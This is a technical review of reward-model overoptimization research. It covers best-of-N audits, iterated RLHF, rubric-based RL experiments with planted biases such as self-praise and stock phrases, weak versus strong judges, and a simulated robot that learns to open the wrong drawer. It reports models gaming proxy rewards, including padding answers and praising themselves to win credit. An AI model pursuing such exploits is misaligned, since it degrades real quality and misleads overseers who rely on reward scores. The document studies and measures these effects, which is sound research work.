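*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) describes an experiment that used accuracy on grade-school maths problems as the true measure of quality. Several language models judged the trained model's solutions, and their combined judgment served as the reward. Accuracy rose at first and then fell while the reward kept rising, as had also happened with a single evaluator.

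### Direct preference optimization and larger judges

Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on comparisons without a separate reward model. Solving the formula for the optimal trained model under a KL penalty β for the reward gives

r = β × log(trained probability / initial probability) + a constant for each prompt.

DPO adjusts the model until these implied rewards fit the comparisons. The highest-scoring outputs are the ones whose probability has risen by the largest factor. Wang and colleagues report that Rafailov and colleagues found a similar decline in quality with DPO at high KL divergence, sometimes before training had finished one pass through the data.

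Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, used larger models and an online form of DPO, in which the model keeps writing new pairs of stories and a proxy judge chooses between them. They trained a gold judge with 32 billion parameters on 21,000 pairs of Reddit stories to predict which story in each pair had more votes. It agreed with the votes on 79% of held-out pairs. They then trained the proxy judges, with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters, on the gold judge's choices.

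The study reports Elo ratings, in which a 400-point lead means 10-to-1 odds of winning a comparison. In one run with a proxy that reasoned before its verdict, the proxy rating rose from 1,808 to 1,971 between steps 320 and 460, while the gold rating fell from 803 to 501. These ratings imply that the later model's stories would win about 72% of comparisons judged by the proxy, but the earlier model's would win about 85% of those judged by the gold judge. The ratings are noisy, though. In a related run, the gold rating jumped 128 points in ten steps.

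Other runs showed little decline. Proxies that gave a verdict without reasoning led to a higher peak gold rating than reasoning proxies in seven of eight matched comparisons. Their runs lost an average of 60 points from peak to finish, compared with 130 for the reasoning proxies. The reasoning proxies had agreed with the gold judge more often on human-written stories, so accuracy on a fixed set of comparisons didn't predict how well a proxy would work in training. Stronger optimization, through a lower DPO penalty, also gave higher gold ratings over the range tested.

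With reasoning proxies, the 8-billion-parameter model peaked around step 130, the 4-billion one around step 320, and the smaller ones near the end of training. Gao, Schulman and Hilton found that models of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters peaked at almost the same KL divergence. The two results may be compatible, since a larger model may move further from its starting point at each step.

### Retraining the reward model

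Developers can also collect new comparisons on the trained model's outputs, retrain the reward model and optimize again. Gao, Schulman and Hilton used their formula to predict the benefit. If α and β stay constant and a developer splits the total distance d into k equal rounds, the final gold score rises by β × d × log k. A second round adds 0.69 × β × d, a third adds 0.41 × β × d and a fourth 0.29 × β × d. Retraining would not reduce the regressional loss.

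In *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) tested four rounds of RLHF with a 7-billion-parameter gold model, a 410-million-parameter policy (the model being trained) and proxies of 70 or 160 million parameters. In the first round, the gold score fell below zero at distances beyond about 200 nats, but by the fourth it stayed positive at similar distances. Most of the improvement came in the first three rounds, and a little overoptimization remained.

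The shrinking gains resemble the log k prediction, but the experiment doesn't test it directly. The formula assumes that each round continues from the last, whereas the most reliable method restarted the policy from its initial state each round and trained the reward model on all comparisons so far. When Wolf and colleagues continued from the previous policy, it often failed to recover from early overoptimization. They attribute this partly to its outputs becoming less varied. Less variety may also make new comparisons less useful. If 98% of outputs contain an exploit, only about 4% of random pairs include one output with it and one without.

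Averaging the reward models from all rounds gave no significant gain over using the latest one. With the larger proxies, ensembles came close to the results of pooling all the comparisons.

Wolf and colleagues also note that average scores can hide disagreements among high rewards, so they rescaled the proxy and gold scores to the same mean and variance and measured the distance between the two distributions. This distance grew again at high KL divergence in every round, most rapidly in the first. However, the measure can't identify exploits because it doesn't compare the two scores of the same output. A proxy that reversed the gold ranking could still have an identical score distribution.

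### Better rubrics in health and finance

The theorem in *Chasing the Tail* implies that errors among the best outputs matter most under strong optimization. Zhang and colleagues tried to reduce those errors by showing pairs of answers to GPT-4.1 and asking it to add criteria that distinguished them. The "good" answers came from Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, the "great" ones from the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the "diverse" ones from a wider set of strong models.

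Qwen3-8B-Base was then trained on each rubric with GRPO. GPT-4.1 also judged how often the trained model's answers beat those of Qwen3-8B. HealthBench and PRBench, two benchmarks with expert-written criteria, provided a separate check.

| Rubric | Health win rate | HealthBench | Finance win rate | PRBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Initial | 21.7% | 0.300 | 37.2% | 0.269 |
| One good pair | 22.4% | 0.291 | 39.1% | 0.269 |
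| One great pair | 26.5% | 0.316 | 42.2% | 0.284 |
| Four great pairs | 31.4% | 0.335 | 48.9% | 0.296 |
| Four great and diverse pairs | 34.4% | 0.351 | 49.6% | 0.302 |

In longer runs, models trained on the initial rubric or on a rubric refined with a single pair peaked early, and then their win rates and benchmark scores fell quickly. When the rubric was refined with four great and diverse pairs, the decline came much later. The benchmark results matter because GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and judged the wins, so the win rates alone could reflect its own preferences.

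Zhang and colleagues attribute the improvement to greater accuracy on high-quality answers. In support of this, training results improved when they replaced the good pair with a great one, while the rubric's agreement with GPT-4.1 rose from 42.2% to 45.8% on pairs of better answers and fell from 67.9% to 66.7% on pairs of worse ones. (Ties count as errors, which is one reason the figures can be below 50%.) Adding diversity to the four great pairs also improved training results, but accuracy fell from 49.2% to 47.9% on better answers and rose from 68.9% to 69.8% on worse ones. With 1,000 prompts, differences this small could be chance.

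The accuracy test also can't detect bad answers with high scores. Its "high-reward" pairs were ordinary outputs of Qwen3-8B, a stronger model than the one being trained, and weren't chosen for their rubric scores. They show how well a rubric distinguishes good answers from each other, but an exploit is a poor answer that the rubric scores as highly as good ones.

### Biases that the gold and proxy models share

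A proxy trained on a gold model's choices also tends to learn the gold model's biases, such as an unearned bonus for length. Training will then raise both scores by making answers longer, which the experiment will count as an improvement. Gao, Schulman and Hilton acknowledge that their design leaves out the gap between labels and what people want, such as when labellers choose an answer that only looks good.

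In a run by Raychev and colleagues with a 4-billion-parameter policy and a proxy that didn't reason, 94% of the stories began with the same line when the gold rating was highest. Each gold verdict compares only two stories, so a judge can't detect that the same line opens hundreds of others. The repeated line may be harmless in any one story, but it shows that a feature can spread through nearly all of a model's outputs without lowering the gold score.

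A different judge, with 235 billion parameters, also compared the best outputs from runs with reasoning and non-reasoning proxies. Based on the gold ratings, the non-reasoning run should win about 68% of comparisons with 4-billion-parameter proxies, but it won 17 of 40. With 14-billion-parameter proxies, it should win 82%, but it won 25 of 40. The samples are small and this judge is also a Qwen3 model, so the test can't establish which judge is right. Raychev and colleagues suggest that the gold and proxy judges may increasingly share the preferences of their original models as outputs become less like human-written stories, but they haven't tested this.

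### Whether a falling average means exploits at the top

For best-of-N, a falling average gold score shows where the problem is, because it reflects a fall in the calibration curve, most likely near rank N/(N + 1). If the average starts to fall at N = 150, answer quality probably declines on average at around the 99th percentile of the initial model's scores. Those answers need not share a trick, because noisy scores for poor answers would have the same effect.

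For a trained model, the average is much less informative. Suppose training raises the average proxy score from 1 to 1.5 and lowers average quality from 1 to 0.8. At least three different changes would produce these averages.

| Change | Outputs after training | Highest-scoring outputs |
|---|---|---|
| A few severe exploits | 10% score 6 with quality −1, and the rest stay at 1 for both | All exploits |
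| A general drift | Every output gains 0.5 in score and loses 0.2 in quality | No worse than the others |
| Exploits replace failures | Half still succeed, with 2 for both, while failures at 0 for both become exploits with score 1 and quality −0.4 | All honest successes |

An expert who read only the highest-scoring outputs would find the exploits in the first case, see nothing unusual in the second, and miss every exploit in the third.

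A few severe exploits are unlikely to explain the worst collapses, given the distances in these experiments. Wolf and colleagues limited answers to 256 tokens, so a distance of 200 nats averages at least about 0.8 nats per token if every answer changed. If only a tenth of the answers had changed, those answers would need to average nearly 8 nats per token, so the initial model would typically have given each of their tokens a probability of about one in 2,500. Fluent text is rarely that improbable, so most of the outputs had probably changed by 200 nats.

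Such outputs can still be in the upper tail of the *initial* model's scores. If those scores are normally distributed and training is optimal, a KL divergence of 10 nats from the initial model raises the average score by about 4.5 standard deviations. The trained model's median output then scores higher than all but about one in 260,000 of the initial model's outputs.

The gold model scores every output, so experimenters could plot gold scores against proxy ranks for each prompt, but most published results are averages. Gao, Schulman and Hilton give the answers selected for one riddle, "What is full of holes but still holds water?" At N = 10, best-of-N returned "A sponge", with a proxy score of 0.23 and a gold score of 0.48. From N = 100 to 1,000, it returned an answer about a tornado, with a proxy score of 0.90 and a gold score of −0.34. At N = 30,000, it returned an answer about a pothole,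 which had both the highest proxy score, 0.95, and the highest gold score, 0.55. Every listed answer with a higher proxy score than the sponge is wrong, including the pothole answer, which the gold model also scored above the sponge.

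## Audits of fixed answer pools with known correctness

A gold reward model can share a proxy's biases, so a pool audit instead uses maths, science and coding questions whose answers a program can check. An experimenter generates many answers to each question, scores them all with the reward model, checks them for correctness independently of the scores, and calculates the share that is correct at each score rank. These shares give a direct estimate of the calibration curve.

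Averaging over all the ways to draw N answers from one pool also gives the best-of-N result for every N up to the pool's size. In a pool of 32, the answer with the j-th lowest score is selected in a fraction C(j − 1, N − 1) / C(32, N) of the draws, where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. One of the four highest-scoring answers is selected in 70% of the draws at N = 8, and the top answer is always selected at N = 32.

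A fixed pool contains only answers the model wrote before being trained on the reward. A pool with 32 answers to each of 512 prompts has 16,384 answers, so the one-in-10,000 exploit from the first section would appear once or twice. That is too rare to affect the results, but training could later make the exploit the model's usual answer.

### Thirteen reward models on five tasks

Gui and colleagues audited 13 reward models on PPE, a public dataset with about 512 prompts per task and 32 answers per prompt from four language models. The five tasks were competition maths (MATH), graduate-level science questions (GPQA), multiple-choice exam questions (MMLU-Pro), short Python programs (MBPP+) and instructions for which a program can check compliance (IFEval). For each of the 65 combinations of reward model and task, they compared the share of correct answers among the four highest-scoring answers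 with the share among all 32.

The top four were correct less often than average in only six combinations, all on the Python task. In the table, rank accuracy is how often a correct program outscores an incorrect one, so 0.5 is chance. The losses are in percentage points of correctness.

| Reward model | Rank accuracy | Top four compared with average | Best N | Loss from best N to N = 32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
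| Eurus-7B | 0.54 | −1.4 | 2 | 5.9 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.51 | −2.8 | 2 | 4.3 |
| Starling-7B | 0.39 | −15.7 | 1 | 16.5 |
| InternLM2-1.8B | 0.46 | −3.9 | 1 | 4.5 |
| InternLM2-7B | 0.45 | −11.4 | 1 | 17.1 |
| Nemotron-340B | 0.48 | −6.8 | 1 | 7.6 |

Eurus is the only one of the 65 with a statistically supported rise followed by a fall. With Starling, InternLM2-7B and Nemotron, selection at every N above 1 does worse than taking a single answer at random. The losses for the other two are less well supported and could be due to chance.

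These failures don't look much like the extremal effect. Four of the six reward models rank programs worse than chance overall. Starling is wrong in 61% of comparisons, so reversing its scores would improve its ranking. Even Eurus ranks programs barely better than chance overall, and its peak at N = 2 suggests that quality starts to fall around the 67th percentile of scores. None of the 65 combinations pairs a good overall ranking with a bad top eighth.

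How well a reward model works can also depend on which language model wrote the programs. The programs Eurus scored highest were correct 13.0 points more often than average when Llama-3-8B wrote them, but 12.7 points less often when Claude 3 Haiku did. For Claude 3 Haiku, best-of-N accuracy at N = 32 was 17.8 points below its peak. The other five reward models also improved results for some language models and worsened them for others, so an N that is safe for one model's answers may be unsafe for another's.

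Gui and colleagues compared the incorrect programs in the top four with other incorrect programs. The high-scoring ones were about 13% longer, slightly more likely to run and to define the required function, and 13 percentage points more likely to have explanatory text outside the code. They were also 13 points less likely to include examples or assertions. These wrong answers look polished, and an expert would have to check each program's logic to notice the problem. The comparison can't establish that polish caused the high scores.

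### A maths failure that depended on the input format

In a second audit with much larger pools, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct generated 256 answers to each of the 500 problems in MATH-500, a subset of MATH, and to each of 1,319 grade-school problems from GSM8K. Four reward models scored every answer, once with the question and once without it. With the question included, none of them showed a statistically supported decline up to N = 256.

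The only clear failure was Tulu-3 8B on MATH-500 when it saw only the answers. Two other tests kept the usual conversation format but replaced the question with a placeholder or a question from another problem.

| What Tulu saw | Rank accuracy | Top 1% compared with average | Best N tested | Loss by N = 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Question and answer | 0.74 | +5.4 | 64 | 0.5 (not significant) |
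| Answer only | 0.58 | −3.1 | 4 | 6.0 |
| Placeholder and answer | 0.70 | +4.9 | 96 | 0.8 (not significant) |
| Wrong question and answer | 0.61 | +2.3 | 16 | 1.0 (not significant) |

Tulu failed in the answer-only test but not in the placeholder test, although both withheld the question. The answer-only test had also moved the answer from the assistant's turn to the user's turn, an unusual input format for the reward model. This change is an important confound, and the missing question alone doesn't explain the failure. On GSM8K, the answer-only format caused no clear failure.

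Tulu's answer-only failure also began well below the highest scores. In an exact calculation, correctness peaked at N = 3, which corresponds to roughly the 75th percentile of scores. The top-scoring 1% of answers were shorter than the rest and less likely to mark a final answer, so a preference for longer answers can't explain the result.

### Predicting failures and capping N

Gui and colleagues then tested whether a developer can use an audit to decide when to lower N. They split the prompts for each combination in half. If the top four answers in one half were correct less often than average, they chose the best N from eight options between 1 and 32. Otherwise they kept N = 32. They measured the effect on the other half and repeated the process with the halves swapped, which gave 130 tests. The N that worked best on the first half clearly beat 32 on the second in nine of the 130 tests,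 eight on code and one on GPQA.

They used AUC to compare three ways of predicting these nine cases. AUC is the probability that a measure ranks a random case where a cap helps above a random case where it doesn't, so chance is 0.5. Correctness among the top four had an AUC of 0.983 and ordinary rank accuracy had 0.972, a difference well within the margin of error. The spread of the highest scores, which requires no correctness labels, had an AUC of 0.355, below chance.

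In theory, measuring the correctness of the top-scored answers should detect faults that rank accuracy misses, such as the simulated reward in the third section that failed despite 83% accuracy. These pools contained no such case. The reward models that did badly on their top-scored answers also ranked answers badly in general, so either measure could identify them. Unlike rank accuracy, correctness at the top also indicates which values of N are at risk.

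The caps raised correctness by an average of 0.9 points over all 65 combinations and 9.2 points over the six failures. For four of the six, the best cap was N = 1, which means ignoring the reward model. A softer rule, which chose randomly among all 32 answers with a tuned preference for higher ranks, did about as well as the caps, gaining 0.7 points over all combinations and 9.2 over the failures.

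### Larger pools and gentler selection

A pool of 32 answers is too small to measure the top 1%. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, generated about 20,000 answers per prompt and tested best-of-N at N = 8,192. The table gives the relative change in accuracy for one language model, Phi-3-Mini, compared with taking a single answer. "Pessimism" is an alternative selection rule they propose.

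| Reward model | GSM8K: best-of-N | GSM8K: pessimism | MMLU: best-of-N | MMLU: pessimism | MATH: best-of-N | MATH: pessimism |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OASST (1.4B) | −5.6% | +0.9% | −5.6% | −0.7% | +3.3% | +3.4% |
| Gemma-RM (2B) | +4.1% | +5.6% | +7.6% | +14.3% | +15.4% | +18.4% |
| Llama-RM (3B) | +12.1% | +12.0% | +25.4% | +24.5% | +41.7% | +41.5% |
| ARMO (7B) | +13.1% | +12.4% | +16.2% | +21.1% | +21.7% | +26.7% |

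The margins of error are about one point on GSM8K and four to six on the other tasks, so many of the differences between the two rules aren't significant. Only the smallest reward model gave lower accuracy than no selection. The others still gave large gains when nearly every selected answer came from the top 0.1% of scores. Accuracy might have been higher still at a smaller N, but results at a single large N can't show whether it was.

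The paper also bounds the harm selection can do. Let ε² be the average squared difference between proxy and true reward over the original model's answers. Best-of-N makes any given answer at most N times as likely, so the average squared error of the selected answer is at most Nε², and its average error is at most √(Nε²). For example, if the proxy is wrong by the full range of the reward on one answer in 1,000 and exact on the rest, ε² is 0.001 and the bound reaches the full range at N = 1,000. Huang and colleagues prove that for some reward models the harm grows at about this rate.

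A larger N also helps by making the pool more likely to contain a good answer. The N needed depends on *coverage*, a measure of how much probability the original model gives to good answers. N must therefore be large enough to find good answers but small enough to avoid the reward model's errors. In the worst case, the shortfall is proportional to ε^(2/3) even with the best N, but proportional to ε with the best possible method.

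The pessimism rule separates the two roles. It sets a score threshold, controlled by a parameter β, and picks an answer at random with probability proportional to how far its score exceeds the threshold. If scores are uniform between 0 and 1 and β is 0.005, the threshold is 0.9, and the rule has a 19% chance of picking an answer from the top 1%, however many answers the developer draws. Best-of-8,192 would almost always pick an answer from the top 1%.

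The comparison in the table somewhat favours pessimism because it uses the best β for each case but keeps N fixed at 8,192. The paper's theory predicts that a well-chosen N would do nearly as well as pessimism on tasks where answers are simply right or wrong.

Khalaf and colleagues also used large pools, with 12,600 answers to each of 800 general prompts. AlpacaRM, a reward model trained on human preferences, supplied the true reward, so these pools have the same weakness as any that rely on a gold model. The proxies were small reward models trained on 10,000 to 80,000 comparisons labelled by AlpacaRM, in some cases with a quarter of the labels wrong. As N grew, true reward rose and then fell with some proxies and fell from the start with others, the same two patterns as in the coding audit.

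Their remedy, HedgeTune, takes a sample of answers with both proxy and true scores, converts the proxy scores to ranks, and solves for the selection strength at which the expected true reward stops rising. It can tune N in best-of-N, the preference for higher scores in a softer rule, or μ in Best-of-Poisson, a variant of best-of-N in which the number of answers drawn is one plus a Poisson variable with mean μ. In Best-of-Poisson, the winner's rank u has density (μu + 1)e^(μ(u − 1)), close to the exponential weighting that a KL penalty produces. A developer can therefore approximate the effect of training at many penalty strengths without training a model. Best-of-Poisson doesn't prevent overoptimization by itself, since true reward also falls if μ is too large.

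### What the shape of the score tail can reveal

All these audits need correctness labels or a trusted judge. Looking only at the scores would take much less work. One reason to try this is that the theory of independent errors links heavy-tailed error to worse outcomes.

Kwa and colleagues measured the tails of the score distributions of two open reward models, an OpenAssistant model with 1.4 billion parameters and Starling-7B. The OpenAssistant model's scores for 30,000 sequences of random tokens and Starling's scores for 16,000 outputs of Llama-7B-chat were both approximately normal. Starling's scores for random tokens were ambiguous, with a heavier tail than a normal distribution and one outlier.

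Sampling rarely reaches extreme scores, so "Catastrophic Goodhart" also searched for token sequences that Starling would score highly. The highest-scoring sequence it found was extremely improbable and scored only a few points above ordinary text. Using that sequence in 1% of answers would add about 13 nats of KL divergence and raise the average reward by less than 0.03. The search found nothing like the exploits in the catastrophic Goodhart theorem, though it couldn't cover all possible sequences.

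Yet in the coding audit, the programs Starling-7B scored highest were worse than those any other reward model scored highest. The two tests used different kinds of text, so its score tail could be heavier for programs. Still, its light-tailed scores on ordinary chat did not indicate that the programs it scored highest would usually be worse than average.

*Best-of-Tails* (Hsu, Lei and Chen, 2026) nevertheless uses the shape of the score distribution to choose how it selects answers. It rescales scores to run from 0 to 1 and assumes that the share of answers within a distance u of the maximum is about u^(1/κ). It estimates κ for each prompt from that prompt's highest scores. It weights answers almost exponentially by score when κ is small, which is close to best-of-N, and moves toward the linear weighting of the pessimism rule when κ is large.

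Here a "heavy tail" means that many answers score near the maximum, not that a few have enormous errors. With κ = 10, 63% of answers score above 0.99, while with κ = 0.1, only one in 1,000 scores above 0.5. The argument for caution when κ = 10 is that the answers hardly differ in score, so strong selection gains little and still exposes the user to the reward model's errors. When κ = 0.1, high scores are rare and a cautious rule would often miss them.

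Hsu and colleagues tested their method on GSM8K, MMLU and MATH with three language models and four reward models, using pools of 4,096 answers and N up to 1,024. They also tested it on general prompts with AlpacaRM as the true reward. They report that best-of-N often declined at large N, that pessimism levelled off early, and that their method reached higher true reward than pessimism and did not decline.

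Their results don't directly contradict the AUC of 0.355. Gui and colleagues used a simple measure of spread, not κ, and asked which combinations of reward model and task would benefit from a smaller N. Best-of-Tails chooses a rule for each prompt, and its analysis takes the reward model's average error as given, so it can weigh gains against risks even if κ gives no information about where the errors are.

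The two papers conflict over the broader claim in *Best-of-Tails* that the best strategy depends critically on the tail of the reward distribution. Exchanging the correctness labels of the top-scoring and lowest-scoring answers in any pool leaves every score, and therefore κ, unchanged. Scores alone can't distinguish the two pools, even if aggressive selection works well in the original and selecting by reward no longer helps after the exchange. The method could still help in practice if κ is related to error in real reward models, but testing this would require pools with known correctness. PPE isn't suitable because its scores have no common maximum and Hsu and colleagues warn that estimates of κ can be unreliable with fewer than 50 answers per prompt.

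## Training experiments with planted biases or a stronger second judge

Unlike selecting from a fixed pool of answers, which adds no exploits to the pool, training changes the model that writes the answers. An exploit that earns a high reward therefore makes similar exploits more likely in the next batch.

Suppose an exploit starts as one output in 10,000, outscores everything else by one point, and each training step multiplies its odds by 1.1. Its share reaches 1% after about 48 steps, 50% after about 97 and 99% after about 145. At step 48, the exploits are the top 1% of the current model's outputs by score, so an expert reading that top 1% would see only exploits. By step 145, almost every output gets the exploit's score. The odds grow at a constant rate, but the average reward barely moves for the first 50 steps and then climbs steeply.

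Real training is less regular, because it can only reinforce outputs that the model produces. A batch of 1,000 outputs would include a one-in-10,000 exploit about 10% of the time, so when the exploit starts to become more common depends partly on luck.

### Planting a known bias

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, built an environment called CHERRL to measure this kind of growth. One language-model judge scores each answer from 0 to 1 against a rubric. A second judge checks only whether the answer has one chosen feature. The training reward is

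clean score + 0.5 × (1 if the answer has the feature, 0 if not).

The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on this reward with GRPO and used Qwen3.5-27B for both judges. Two of the researchers also graded a sample of answers to check the clean score, and their grades differed from it by 0.095 on average.

The four planted features were particular words or phrases (such as "feel free"), a fixed layout, a warm or reassuring tone, and self-praise (such as a closing remark that the answer fully meets the user's needs). Each feature had one run on VerInstruct, a dataset for instruction following, and one on HealthBench, a dataset of health questions. In six of the eight runs, the training reward kept rising while the clean score levelled off or fell.

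The study defines the onset of hacking as the first step at which two smoothed measures both pass their thresholds. One is the average gap between the training reward and the clean score. The other is the share of answers with the feature among those scoring at least 0.99. The study tried 12 pairs of thresholds and used the most common onset step.

| Dataset and feature | Onset (step) | Range over thresholds | Early odds ratio |
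|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench, tone | 68 | 68–79 | 1.02 |
| HealthBench, words | 91 | 91–95 | 0.91 |
| VerInstruct, words | 116 | 115–161 | 1.09 |
| VerInstruct, layout | 301 | 301–443 | 0.86 |
| HealthBench, self-praise | 460 | 460–466 | 0.57 |
| VerInstruct, self-praise | 478 | 478–492 | 0.53 |

The odds ratio compares how often the feature appeared in successful answers (those with a clean score above 0.5) and unsuccessful ones during the first 60 steps. A ratio below 1 means the feature was more common in failures. Features with lower ratios tended to take hold later. Wang and colleagues suggest that training reinforces a feature along with the good answers it appears in, which is how traits spread without any bonus in the experiments by Soubki and colleagues.

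This explanation is plausible, but the ratios are noisy. For the layout feature on VerInstruct, the ratio was 0.86 over the first 60 steps and 1.01 over the first 30. The ratios for the four earliest onsets range only from 0.86 to 1.09, so a shift of that size could change their order. Only self-praise has a ratio clearly different from the rest. The odds ratio also does not account for how common a feature is. By the covariance rule, a feature in 10% of answers should spread much faster at first than one in 0.1%, even if their odds ratios are equal.

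### How fast the planted exploits spread

In five of the six runs, use of the feature rose by at least 40% within 100 steps of onset. With planted words on HealthBench, use rose from 20% at step 93 to 60% at step 111, so the odds of use grew by about 10% per step, the same rate as in the made-up example above.

The exception was the layout feature on VerInstruct, which took about 140 steps to go from 20% to 30%. When asked directly for each feature, Qwen3-4B produced the layout only 66% of the time, compared with at least 95% for the other three. A model can apparently be slow to adopt an exploit because it isn't good at producing it.

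A larger bonus made the onset earlier but had less effect on the speed of the rise that followed. For planted words on HealthBench, the onset came at step 133 with a bonus of 0.3, step 91 with 0.5 and step 70 with 1.0. The rise from 20% to 60% took 29, 18 and 20 steps respectively. GRPO may partly explain this, because it usually divides each advantage by the spread of rewards, which a larger bonus also increases.

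These exploits can reach the upper tail by design. No honest answer can score above 1, so every answer above 1 has the planted feature. A poor answer with the feature might score 0.3 + 0.5 = 0.8, which is below the best honest answers. The onset measure leaves out that answer because it counts the feature only among answers scoring at least 0.99. It also doesn't compare those answers with the rest, so it can't show whether the feature was concentrated at the top.

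The reward gap is more informative. It equals 0.5 times the share of *all* answers that received the bonus, so the onset thresholds of 0.08 to 0.12 correspond to 16% to 24% of answers. By the time the gap reached these thresholds, the exploit was already too common to be confined to the top few percent of the current model's scores.

All six hacked models scored lower on their domain's benchmark than a model trained without the bonus, but some scored higher than before training. Qwen3-4B scored 42.8 on HealthBench before training and 47.4 after training without the bonus. It scored 44.4 after training with planted words, 43.2 with planted tone and 36.1 with planted self-praise. A developer who compared only the scores from before and after training would have seen a slight improvement in two of these three hacked runs.

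### A weak judge and a stronger panel

CHERRL's experimenters knew which feature to count, but nobody knows an ordinary judge's errors in advance. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) therefore used a panel of three stronger models (GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6) to mark the same answers against the same criteria. The panel had no influence on training.

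Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct was trained on medical and science questions with either a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, or a strong one, GPT-OSS-120B. On the initial model's answers, the weak judge agreed with the panel's majority on 83% of medical criteria and 76% of science criteria. The strong judge agreed on 92% in both subjects.

Every 25 steps, the researchers identified the criteria that the training judge now marked as met but hadn't at the previous checkpoint. They calculated the share of these criteria, weighted by importance, that all three panel members rejected.

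| Training judge | Medical | Science |
|---|---|---|
| Weak | rose from 39% to 65% | rose from 63% to 75% |
| Strong | 15–21%, no upward trend | 19–28%, no upward trend |

In larger models, with 14 and 32 billion parameters, the error rate under the weak medical judge also started near 39% and rose by about 25 percentage points.

These figures cover only newly credited criteria, so they do not mean that 65% of the total reward was false. Some of the rise could also come from borderline cases, which may account for most of the changes in credit between checkpoints once answers stop improving.

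HealthBench scores also declined under the weak medical judge, from a peak of 0.293 at step 200 to 0.277 by step 450, losing a quarter of their gain. Under the strong judge, the score reached 0.319 at step 350 and was still 0.316 at the end. Each setting had only one training run, so some of the difference could be due to chance.

GPT-5.4 and a smaller model also sorted 53,447 wrongly credited criteria by type of error. In 36%, the answer met only some of the criterion's several requirements. In 35%, the judge gave credit for something the answer left unstated or unsupported. In 29%, it accepted a related idea or the right general topic. The weak judge made about seven times as many errors as the strong one, but the mix of error types was similar for both and barely changed during training.

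The weak judge had already wrongly credited about 10% of medical criteria and 20% of science criteria on the initial model's answers, and training produced more errors of the same kinds, which doesn't fit a rare trick taking over. Mahmoud and colleagues analysed rubrics with about 26 criteria per prompt, so a typical false credit raises an answer's score by roughly 4% of the range. Many errors of this size would shift the whole score distribution without creating obvious outliers. This is an inference from the size of the errors, since the study measured criteria and not the ranks of answers.

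They also tested a stopping signal that needs no panel. The model writes answers with the rubric in its prompt, and they measure how much less probability it assigns to those answers without the rubric. In all four runs, this difference was smallest within 100 steps of the peak in the panel's score. The training judge's own reward peaked at or near the end of every run, so it was not a useful warning under the weak judge.

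### Better rubric scores, worse answers

Even with the strong judge, a problem remained that could not be detected from the panel's rubric marks. In the medical run with this judge, the panel preferred the trained model's answers on 86% of prompts when it used the rubric, but preferred the initial model's answers on 78% when it did not. On a seven-point scale, the trained model's answers gained 1.1 points for completeness but lost 0.9 for factual correctness and 2.9 for conciseness.

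About 90% of the rubric weight was for including something, such as a fact or a disclaimer, and 9% was for avoiding errors or other faults. A model could therefore earn reward by adding material, and the average medical answer became 2.8 times as long.

The judges may have preferred the initial model partly because the instructions for the comparison without a rubric told them to put a short, accurate answer above a longer one with several errors. HealthBench can't settle the matter either, because about 76% of its rubric weight is also for including something. Its scores could therefore rise for the same reason as the training reward.

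### A robot that opens the wrong drawer

Average quality can rise while one exploit spreads. In *CRITICHACK*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained a simulated robot arm to open the middle drawer of a cabinet. The reward came from Robometer, a model that estimates from eight video frames whether the robot has followed an instruction. The simulator separately recorded which drawer opened. A comparison group trained directly on how far the middle drawer opened.

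| | Success | Wrong drawer | Other failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 17% | 14% | 69% |
| Trained on Robometer | 27% | 25% | 48% |
| Trained on the simulator's record | 31% | 16% | 53% |

Training on Robometer raised success by 10.2 percentage points and wrong-drawer failures by 10.9. A developer who tracked only the success rate would have concluded that training was working. The effect also carried over to a physical robot. In 120 trials per policy, the wrong-drawer rate was 8% for the initial policy, 24% after training on Robometer and 10% after training on the simulator's record.

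The wrong-drawer attempts scored nearly as high as successes, not in the extreme upper tail. Before training, their mean score was 0.61, compared with 0.64 for successes and 0.32 for all attempts. Robometer scored a random success above a random failure 85% of the time, but above a random wrong-drawer failure only 54% of the time. The 85% figure hid this weakness because 83% of the failures were of other kinds, which Robometer usually scored low.

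Successes and wrong-drawer failures (the exploit) both increased because both scored well above average, in line with the rule that Shapira and colleagues give for weak optimization. Reweighting the initial policy's attempts by the exponential of their reward predicted a rise of 9.7 points in successes and 7.2 in wrong-drawer failures. The measured rises over eight runs were 10.0 and 10.2. Reweighting can't account for behaviour that training creates, which may explain why it underestimated the rise in wrong-drawer failures.

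### When wrong-drawer attempts had the highest scores

The exploit did reach the very top of the score distribution in a second experiment, which used a different drawer layout and a policy already trained on learned rewards. The initial policy's wrong-drawer attempts scored 0.70 on average, while its successes scored 0.63. Among 20,992 attempts recorded before and during training, 13 of the 16 with the highest Robometer scores opened the wrong drawer, so reviewing those 16 would have exposed the problem.

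Success still rose by 8.4 points, and wrong-drawer failures rose by 3.8. Moderate training mostly replaced low-scoring attempts, and successes and wrong-drawer failures both scored far higher than those attempts. Both increased from the first checkpoint, with success up 1.1 points and wrong-drawer failures up 0.7 after ten of the 40 iterations. Stopping early would have limited both the exploit and the improvement in success.

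Stronger selection gave a different result in another set-up, where training could only change how often the policy used each of 24 fixed random inputs. GRPO concentrated on the inputs with the highest scores. Across two runs, wrong-drawer failures rose from 22 to 107 of 128 attempts, while successes fell from 22 to 8. The policy now used the exploit in most attempts, and the problem was visible in the success rate too.

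### Exploits that disappeared or never spread

An exploit that is common before training can also disappear during training. In another task, Luo and colleagues trained the robot to place a red cube on a block, with a decoy cube of nearly the same red beside it. The initial policy chose a cube mostly by its position, and Robometer gave higher scores to stacks made from one of the two positions. When the decoy was in that position, the share of attempts that stacked the wrong cube rose from 20% to 69% during training. With the cubes swapped, it fell from 18% to zero.

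The difference comes from what the exploit replaces. A wrong-drawer attempt could replace a low-scoring failure, so it only had to beat the average to spread. A wrong stack replaced a correct one, so it spread only if it outscored correct stacks. The researchers predicted the results for both placements before training, using only the initial policy's attempts.

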